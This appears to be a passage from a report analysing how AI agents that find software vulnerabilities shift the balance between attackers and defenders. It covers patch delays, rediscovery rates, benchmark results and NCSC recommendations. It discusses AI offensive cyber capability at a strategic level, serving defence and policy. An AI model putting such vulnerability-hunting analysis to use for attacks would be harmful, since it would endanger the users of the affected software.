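Defenders seldom fix flaws as soon as they find them. Suppose 10% of the flaws they have found are still unpatched on the system under attack. Attackers can then use any of those flaws that they have also found, in addition to flaws only they know about.

However, the two sides may find many of the same flaws, especially if they use the same AI models. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised search tools might produce more overlap than people do, which would favour defence. The last column again assumes immediate fixes, but with enough overlap to halve the chance that attackers find a flaw defenders miss.

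| q | Original example | 10% of found flaws unpatched | More overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 93% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% | 60% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% | 9% |

Slow patching hardly matters when defenders find few flaws, but it removes most of the benefit of finding nearly all of them. When defenders find 99% of flaws, slow patching raises the attacker's chance of success from 18% to 90%. A defender with a very large search budget may therefore gain more from patching faster than from searching more.

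Developers also keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose both sides search so quickly that they find each new flaw on the day of its release. The attacker can still use it until the repair is in place, so the average number of usable flaws at any time is

new flaws per month × months needed to repair each one

If a product gains one flaw a month and its users take 60 to 90 days to install a fix, attackers always have two or three flaws to choose from. More searching after release can't reduce that number.

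Searching before release can reduce the number of usable flaws, because users never receive the flaws that developers catch in time. In the code-review test, each of the four best agents found about three in four of the vulnerabilities, and three of the leading agents together found about nine in ten. A developer who caught nine in ten would cut the two or three usable flaws to 0.2 or 0.3. All eight agents together found only one more vulnerability than the best four. Three agents that each missed a quarter of the vulnerabilities independently would together miss under 2%, but the three leading agents missed about 10%. The agents tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, which limits how much defenders gain by adding agents, though an attacker who uses the same agents will miss them too.

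### How many flaws there are, and who else finds them

Real software's position on the curve depends on how many flaws it contains and how many of them each side has found. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* compares a program with six vulnerabilities to one with 6,000. Fixing one flaw makes a noticeable difference to the first but almost none to the second. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, argues that people treated vulnerabilities as sparse mainly because their tools were slow to find them.

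The result in the worked example depends heavily on the density of flaws. With 2,000 flaws instead of 20, both sides would have to find 99.99% of them, rather than 99%, before the attacker's chance fell back to 18%. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, reported earlier research concluding that a defender must work much harder to prevent a single break-in than a dedicated attacker must to achieve one.

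Recent searches suggest that the density of flaws varies by project. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release, which points to a high density. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, though the November scan found five more. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, had an experience more like Mozilla's. The relevant number is how many flaws an attacker can use, which may be far smaller than the number of reports.

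Rediscovery rates show how often two searchers find the same flaw. In 2017, RAND researchers studied a private stockpile of zero-day exploits and found that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws after a year, according to CyberScoop. After 14 years the figure was 40%. At a constant rate of 5.7% a year it would have been 56%, so the flaws that were still undiscovered after the early years were probably harder to find.

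Jason Healey of Columbia University objected, in an article by The Intercept (2017), that the study counted only rediscoveries that became public, and so missed flaws that other governments or criminals found and kept secret. That is a serious problem for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. It matters less here, because the question is how often defenders find flaws that an attacker already knows about, and defenders usually publish what they fix.

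Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates when they counted how often different people reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Neither study gives q directly, but both suggest that before AI agents, searchers were on the left side of the curve, where equal growth on both sides helps attackers. If each side has a 6% chance of finding each of 20 flaws, the attacker has a 69% chance of holding at least one that the defender hasn't fixed. Doubling both sides' chances to 12% raises the attacker's chance to 89%.

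AI agents have probably increased the overlap. Repeated reports to the Linux kernel's security list are one sign of this. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "enormous duplication" in a message quoted by GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). A researcher quoted on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) disagreed, having reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project without anyone calling any of them a duplicate. One person's dozen reports are weaker evidence than the experience of maintainers who see all the reports for a project.

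Tests also show that agents often find the same flaws. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Android apps, 76 agent set-ups succeeded but reached only 19 distinct flaws between them, an average of four set-ups per flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheap AI models the files containing flaws that other AI systems had already found. The models could rediscover most of the flaws, but not in any single run. Repeating the scan helped, and dividing the same number of scans among different models helped more, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped.

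Harder flaws are less likely to be found twice. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview.

| Model | Successful attempts | Flaws rediscovered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 6 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 6 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | $3.50 |

GPT-5.5 found three of the six flaws, at about $10 per flaw attempted. That is far more overlap than RAND's figure of 5.7% a year, but six flaws are too few for a precise rate, and each attempt had a specific flaw to find.

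These results make the far left of the curve unlikely for popular software that many people now search with strong agents. The far right also looks unlikely for most of this software, since Firefox and Linux were still yielding hundreds of flaws in 2026, and a new model can reveal flaws that nobody had counted. Most popular software is therefore plausibly somewhere in the middle, where determined attackers probably know of a flaw they can use, and more spending by both sides could raise or lower the risk. Small, stable programs that people have searched heavily may be closer to the safe end.

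### Advantages on each side

Defenders can usually read their own source code, and access to source code made agents more successful in Yang and colleagues' tests. Defenders of open-source projects don't have this advantage, since attackers can read the code too. Research on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more is inconclusive, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe.

Some defenders also get new models first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits when it announced Project Glasswing, according to Fort. That would pay for 5,000 searches as large as the $20,000 one on OpenBSD. Open-weight models are four to six months behind, so these defenders have that long to search with a better model than most attackers can use. The head start does little for users who haven't installed the fixes by the time it ends.

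A defender's search can also protect every user of a program at once. If the program has 10,000 business users, a $1 million search costs $100 per user, and one fix covers them all. However, an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against all 10,000 as well.

Attackers need only one gap, and they choose when to strike. They can save a flaw until they need it, or wait for a better model and search the same software again. Defenders have to be ready all the time, and they can't use agents on their own networks as freely as attackers can. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the obstacle is usually organisational rather than technical, because a defensive action can disrupt the business it is meant to protect. He calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI attacks may therefore grow faster than AI defence.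 The NCSC suggests estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the safest ones first, which often means having an agent advise a person instead of changing a system itself.

Many attacks don't depend on undiscovered flaws, so a company could outspend every attacker on searching for them and still lose its data through a stolen password. Most successful attacks still use known vulnerabilities, weak credentials or deception, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, the trade association techUK's summary of the agency's 2026 report. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, an attack on a public-facing application or an attack on a remote service.

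### Defences that don't depend on outspending anyone

Some defences reduce the number of flaws worth finding, or prevent an attack from succeeding with only one flaw. They cost money to build, but that cost doesn't grow with the attacker's budget. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports a similar argument from the NCSC that finding and patching every flaw can't keep pace with AI, so technology must prevent whole classes of vulnerability and limit the damage from the rest.

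Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out some kinds of flaws, so attackers can't find them however much they spend. In older languages like C, a programmer's mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and many serious exploits start this way. A memory-safe language prevents this by either rejecting the code or stopping the program when it attempts such a write. But most of these languages let programmers switch off the protection in places, and none of them would have prevented Graylog's missing permission check.

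Defenders can go further with formal proof, in which developers specify exactly what a program must do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. If the proof is correct, no amount of searching will find an input that breaks the proven property. Attackers can still look for something the developers forgot to specify, or for a fault in the hardware. A proof about the code also wouldn't have fixed HAWK's weakness, which was in the mathematics of the scheme.

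Removing a system from the internet prevents outside attackers from trying its flaws directly. In the worked example, cutting the number of reachable flaws from 20 to five lowers the attacker's chance of success from 85% to 38% when q is 10%. When q is 50%, the chance falls only from 99.7% to 76%, so removing part of the exposure is much less effective against a strong searcher than removing all of it.

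Separation of privilege means giving each account and program only the access it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one of them doesn't control everything. Suppose an attacker must get through two independent layers, each with 20 flaws. The chance of holding an unfixed flaw in both is the square of the chance for one:

| Chance for one layer | Chance for two layers |
|---|---|
| 18% | 3% |
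| 85% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 99.4% |

A second layer therefore helps most when each layer is already fairly sound. The layers must also be independent, since a stolen administrator password may open both. Both Astra models got through Zero Energy despite its separate network sections, although AISI had turned off one of the usual protections. Irregular found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so strong defences can still stop a leading model, at least within the budgets Irregular allowed.

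### Official advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC published its response to the Zero Energy results in December 2026, in a post by Peter Haigh, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* list its main recommendations:

- Remove internet access from systems that don't need it, put the others behind identity checks or a company VPN (a private, encrypted connection), and keep a record of what is exposed and who owns it.
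- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Monitor continuously, and be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while essential services keep running.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a device, or at least multi-factor login.
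- Protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

Hardly any of this requires an organisation to outspend an attacker on tokens. The repair target is the most ambitious item, because many organisations take months to repair a flaw. For a product that gains one flaw a month, cutting the repair time from 75 days to one day would reduce the average number of usable flaws from 2.5 to 0.03. Few organisations could do that for every system, because they have to check that an update won't break anything, but they could start with internet-facing systems.

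*Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, also includes guidance on assuming that systems have been compromised, because some zero-day attacks are hard to prevent or even detect.

Haigh acknowledges that the British advice isn't new but says it has become more urgent. The organisations that most need to follow it may be the least able to do so. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. The UK government has set up a £2.4 million fund that gives small and medium-sized businesses 75% off certification under Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic security measures.
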